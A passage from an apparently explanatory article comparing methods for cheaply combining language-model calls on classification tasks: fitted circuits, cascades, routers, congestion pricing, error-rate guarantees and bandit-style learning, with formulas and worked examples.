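- predicting which of two replies a person would prefer
- detecting causal claims in political text

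Each pool had seven or eight sources, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Two of the tasks came with 46 and 18 models, and the researchers first reduced each of these sets to eight.

They compared the circuits with single models, majority votes, a method that samples one model repeatedly, three routers and four cascading methods, including FrugalGPT and cascade routing. On all seven tasks, the circuits were more accurate than all the single models, routers and cascades at nearly all budgets. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two labels, so a method cannot do well by always choosing the more common label. Fitting the circuits took one to three minutes per task, while some other methods needed hours.

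The circuits mainly used the models that provided the most information per unit of cost, and neither price nor accuracy alone predicted which models those were. For predicting people's preferences, they were two mid-priced models, which the circuits used for most budgets. For detecting unsafe replies, it was the cheapest model, so the circuits called it on most items and used the expensive models only with the largest budgets.

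The benefit of extra calls depended on how often the models were right about an item. On items where every recorded call was right, the circuits came within 1.3 percentage points of a majority vote's accuracy on four tasks while making 38% to 86% fewer calls. On items where most but not all calls were right, calling models raised accuracy by 5 to 44 points over predicting from the text alone. On items where half or more of the calls were wrong, further calls tended to reinforce the mistake.

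Some of the circuits' advantage probably comes from ordinary supervised learning. The fitted network is a text classifier trained on labelled items from the same task, and consulting it adds no query cost. Routers also read the text, but only to pick a model, and a majority vote has no trained text classifier to draw on. The comparisons also do not show how much exact planning contributes, because no competing method combined the same fitted probabilities with one-step lookahead.

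### What another model is worth

Even a policy that calls every model in its pool makes some mistakes. Khalaf and colleagues bound how much one more model can reduce this minimum error rate:

$$\text{reduction in error rate}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;X_{\text{new}}\mid X_{\text{pool}},\text{text})}.$$

The right-hand side contains the information gain, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), from the new model's output once the text and all the other outputs are known. An exact copy of a deterministic classifier already in the pool adds no information, so its bound is zero however accurate it is.

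The bound can be nearly exact or very loose. Suppose the existing evidence leaves two labels equally likely, and a new model is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It provides 0.020 nats of information, so the bound is 10.0 percentage points, and the error rate falls by 10 points, from 50% to 40%. If the existing evidence instead puts the labels at 20% and 80%, the bound is still 8.0 points, but the new model cannot change the answer, so the error rate does not fall. There is therefore good reason to leave out models with low bounds and to test the others before including them.

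Developers can also use the bound to build a pool, starting with a low-cost model and repeatedly adding the one that provides the most new information. On the four tasks for which Khalaf and colleagues report results, pools of two or three models chosen this way matched the accuracy of the full pool across budgets. The method did better than adding the most accurate models first, the cheapest first, or models in random order. These tests used an earlier version of the fitted network, without hidden types.

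### Why hard items slow the fall in average error

Suppose a system can call each model on an item as often as it likes. If a model is right with probability $a$ on that item, whichever label is correct, each call provides on average

$$(2a-1)\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

units of evidence for the correct label. Dividing by the price gives the model's information rate on the item. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as spending grows, the optimal policy's error on the item falls exponentially at the rate of the best model. Nearly all the spending goes to models with that rate. This agrees with the two-specialist result of Li and colleagues, since one model can fill both roles when its accuracy is the same for both labels.

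Rates are much higher for easy items than for hard ones. If every call costs 1, an item on which the best model is right 90% of the time has a rate of 1.76, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 1.3 more calls on average. At 60% accuracy the rate is 0.081, and the same reduction takes about 28 more calls.

Across many items, the average error falls at a rate of $1/\mathbb{E}[1/I]$, where $I$ is the best information rate on each item. This harmonic mean gives great weight to low rates. If nine in ten items are the easy kind above and one in ten is the hard kind, reducing the average error tenfold takes an average of 4.0 more calls per item, compared with 1.3 if all the items were easy. The hard items take 71% of those 4.0 calls.

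With enough very hard items, the average error no longer falls exponentially as the average cost rises. Suppose that on some share of items, the best model's accuracy is spread evenly over the range just above one half. The theorem then implies that the average error falls only in inverse proportion to the average cost, so halving the error requires doubling the cost.

Real pools can do worse than this because the theorem assumes that every model does at least as well as guessing on every item, which is false for messages like the sarcastic one above. A source that does better on the hardest items, such as a moderator, can therefore help more than more calls to the existing pool.

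### When each query delays other jobs

A call can also have a cost that no price list shows. Guo and colleagues consider an organisation that runs language models on its own servers, where each query lengthens the queue for other jobs. Suppose a server can process $\mu$ queries per second, $\Lambda$ arrive per second, and each second that a job spends waiting or in service adds $h$ to the total cost. Then the cost of the delay from one more query is

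$$\frac{h\mu}{(\mu-\Lambda)^2}=\frac{h}{\mu-\Lambda}+\frac{h\Lambda}{(\mu-\Lambda)^2}.$$

The first term on the right is the job's own expected time at the server, and the second is the extra waiting it causes for other jobs. At $\mu=1$, the total is $h$ when the server is idle, $4h$ at half capacity, and $100h$ at 90% of capacity, where $90h$ of the total falls on other jobs.

Their policy adds this congestion price to each model's fee and solves the recursion for each type of job. Because the prices depend on the traffic that the policy creates, the algorithm repeatedly finds the best plans at the current prices, divides the jobs among all the plans found so far, and recalculates the prices. It stops when no new plan would lower the total cost. The prices reflect long-run average traffic and do not react to the current length of a queue.

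Guo and colleagues also prove that a fixed order of models can be arbitrarily worse than adaptive choice. In their construction, each job can make at most two calls. A screening model answers first, and its answer determines which of two specialists would be more informative. The adaptive policy chooses the specialist after seeing this answer, whereas a fixed order commits to one in advance. As the models become more accurate and the penalty for mistakes rises, the ratio of the fixed order's cost to the adaptive policy's grows without bound. The result depends on the two-call limit, because a longer cascade could consult both specialists.

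The numerical experiments show smaller differences. They used four hypothetical models, two of which specialised in opposite labels, and the researchers chose the models' fees, speeds and accuracies. The table shows how much the congestion-aware adaptive policy reduced total cost.

| Compared with | Job types | Most calls allowed | Average saving | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best fixed order | 1 | 2 | 8.07% | 20.57% |
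| A random mixture of fixed orders | 1 | 2 | 5.08% | 14.43% |
| An adaptive policy that counts only fees | 2 | 3 | 7.06% | 24.71% |
| An adaptive policy that counts fees and processing time | 2 | 3 | 5.80% | 24.42% |

The last row is the main test of congestion prices. The baseline policy already chooses models adaptively and penalizes each query's processing time, but it ignores waiting time. The savings of 5.80% on average and up to 24.42% therefore come from accounting for queues.

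In other experiments with identical models and two types of job, the same simpler policy matched the congestion-aware one exactly at low and moderate traffic. At the heaviest traffic tested, adding congestion prices reduced the cost of serving the jobs by only 2.37%. The method does not directly apply to models behind a public service, where delays also depend on other customers' traffic.

### How close simpler schemes come

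Cascade routing needs only an estimate of how good each model's answer is or will be. At each step it considers every set of models that includes those already called, and values each set by the expected quality of its best answer. This valuation is reasonable only if the system can identify the best answer.

Dekoninck and colleagues evaluated their methods on software repair, where a system can check answers by running tests. They assumed that the system had the true tests for each problem, and their methods beat the simpler ones by up to 14 percentage points. On classification and reasoning tasks, they had no such check and estimated quality mainly from the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words. Cascade routing's advantage on these tasks was at most about 1.2 points. With two labels, knowing which of two conflicting answers is better means knowing the label, so the weaker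 result is more relevant to classification.

A plain cascade can also score worse than picking single models at random when the confidence scores are poor. On the classification tasks with three of Google's Gemma models, picking a single model at random, in proportions that fit the budget, scored an average of 61.7% across budgets. A cascade with confidence thresholds averaged 54.3%, routing 64.4% and cascade routing 64.8%. With three of Meta's Llama models, all four methods scored within 1.3 points of each other.

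*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) examined how many models a cascade should have. FrugalGPT's original experiments had used cascades of three models without comparing them with the best pairs. Bouchard used eight language models, five benchmarks and nine kinds of confidence score, and searched for the best models and thresholds at each budget. In these tests, two-model cascades raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model within budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

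Overfitting is part of the explanation. A search over longer cascades always finds one at least as good on the data used to choose it, but the advantage may not carry over to new items. Overfitting is not the whole explanation, because even when Bouchard chose and scored the cascades on the same data, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks.

The larger problem is that low confidence often marks an item that the next model will also get wrong. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the accuracies of two models. Let $A_1$ be the probability that the first model's confidence is higher on a random item it gets right than on a random item it gets wrong. Let $A_2$ be the corresponding probability when the *second* model's correctness divides the items, still using the first model's confidence. Averaged over all possible shares of items passed on, the cascade's advantage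 over passing on the same share at random is

$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\big(A_1-\tfrac12\big)-\pi_2(1-\pi_2)\big(A_2-\tfrac12\big).$$

Suppose the first model is right 70% of the time, the second is right 85% of the time, and $A_1=0.8$. If $A_2=0.6$, the advantage is 5.0 percentage points. If the confidence score mostly reflects difficulty that both models share, so that $A_2$ is also 0.8, the advantage falls to 2.5 points, even though the score detects the first model's mistakes just as well.

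Bouchard confirmed this with simulated scores. When $A_1=0.9$ and the scores reflected only the current model's correctness, allowing a third model raised accuracy by 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when the scores also reflected shared difficulty. For the real scores, $A_1$ was only between 0.63 and 0.80.

These findings are consistent with Khalaf and colleagues' pools of two or three models. But Bouchard's cascades return one model's answer, so they cannot show how much evidence about the label a third model would add.

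### A guaranteed error rate without a full model

Some platforms would rather limit the error rate than assign a loss to each mistake. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) designed a cascade for this purpose, in which language models judge which of two texts people would prefer. Each judge answers only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger judge. If the last judge is not confident enough either, the system gives no answer.

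The method sets the thresholds using a few hundred items with human judgements. For each judge, it starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates an upper confidence limit on the rate of disagreement with people, and it stops before this limit exceeds the permitted rate. Suppose 200 of the labelled items pass a threshold and the permitted rate is 10%. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, the 90% upper limit is 8.8% and the threshold is acceptable. With 16 disagreements the limit rises to 11.0%, so the method rejects the threshold even though the observed rate is only 8%.

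The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the confidence score, but a poor score leaves more items unanswered. Jung and colleagues therefore prompt each judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and average the results. For GPT-4, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 21.7 to 9.5 percentage points on one dataset. The query cost has to include these repeated calls.

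With 500 labelled items and a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the cascade answered 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 with a simple 90% confidence threshold answered 89.6% of items but met the target in only 42.0% of trials. On conversations with chatbots, the cascade achieved over 80% agreement while answering 79.1% of items, and cheaper models handled 88.1% of those. The models are old, but the guarantee holds whichever models a developer uses, provided new items resemble the labelled ones. It covers the average over all answered items, so the error rate for one kind of message can still be much higher.

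### Learning while the system runs

Belloni and colleagues study a company that has little labelled data and learns from its results. They start from Pandora's box, a classic problem in which a searcher pays to open boxes and keeps one prize. The solution gives each box a reservation index, which is the value of the prize already in hand at which opening the box would just break even. The searcher opens boxes in decreasing order of this index and stops when the best prize so far exceeds every remaining index.

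Suppose a company has a model that produces a usable advertisement 60% of the time at a cost of 0.06, where a usable advertisement is worth 1 and any other is worth nothing. The model's index $\sigma$ satisfies $0.6(1-\sigma)=0.06$, so $\sigma=0.90$. A cheaper model that succeeds 30% of the time at a cost of 0.01 has an index of 0.97, so the company should try the cheaper model first and use the other only if that attempt fails.

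In Belloni and colleagues' version, the company learns the reward only for the output it uses, such as the sales from the advertisement it runs. Their method estimates the indices and a shared reward function from this feedback, using more optimistic estimates for models it has tried less often. Over $T$ requests, the total loss compared with a fully informed policy grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per request falls to about a tenth when there are a hundred times as many requests.

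This solution is poorly suited to labelling. The searcher must see a prize's value on opening the box, but the system cannot tell from a label alone whether it is correct. The method also selects only one output, so two labels that agree count for no more than the better of the two. It is more useful when the models write outputs the system can evaluate, or as an example of how to learn from feedback on only the chosen outputs.

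### When a plain cascade is enough

In the screening example, the best policy is a plain cascade that calls A, passes flagged messages to B and returns B's verdict. This works because A is cheap, B is accurate enough to overrule it, and A's verdict identifies the messages on which B could change the decision. A platform with two such models can calculate the value of information once, to set the order and the stopping rule, and repeat the calculation only when its prior or prices change.

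A richer policy helps more when the models are about equally accurate, so that agreement between them is the main evidence, or when different models are stronger on different topics or labels. It also helps when a limit on calls makes the choice of the second model important, or when the text itself predicts the label well.

A richer policy needs more labelled data, and developers have to run every model on all of it. Khalaf and colleagues' network was least reliable on their smallest task. In the screening example, running both A and B on 1,000 labelled messages costs 300 units in fees. The best plan saves 0.022 units per message over calling A alone, so the platform recovers those fees only after about 14,000 messages, not counting the cost of the labels. Jung and colleagues' method needs only enough labelled items to set one threshold per judge.

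Computation also limits the size of the pool. The probabilities in a circuit depend on the item's text, so the program has to solve the recursion again for each item, and each added model triples the number of states. Cascade routing has up to $2^k$ sets to evaluate for $k$ models, but if removing a model from a set would improve the balance of quality and cost, it can skip every larger set that contains that set.

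Limiting the number of calls per item makes the recursion much smaller. Guo and colleagues calculate that, with ten models, a limit of three calls reduces the number of states from 59,049 to 1,161. They also bound how much the limit can add to the total cost. If labels are equally common, a mistake has a loss of 1 and every model is right 95% of the time on each label, the bound is about 0.04 per item. If the models are right 80% of the time, the bound is 0.26, which is too loose to be useful, so a developer would have to compare the plans with and without the limit directly on a small pool.
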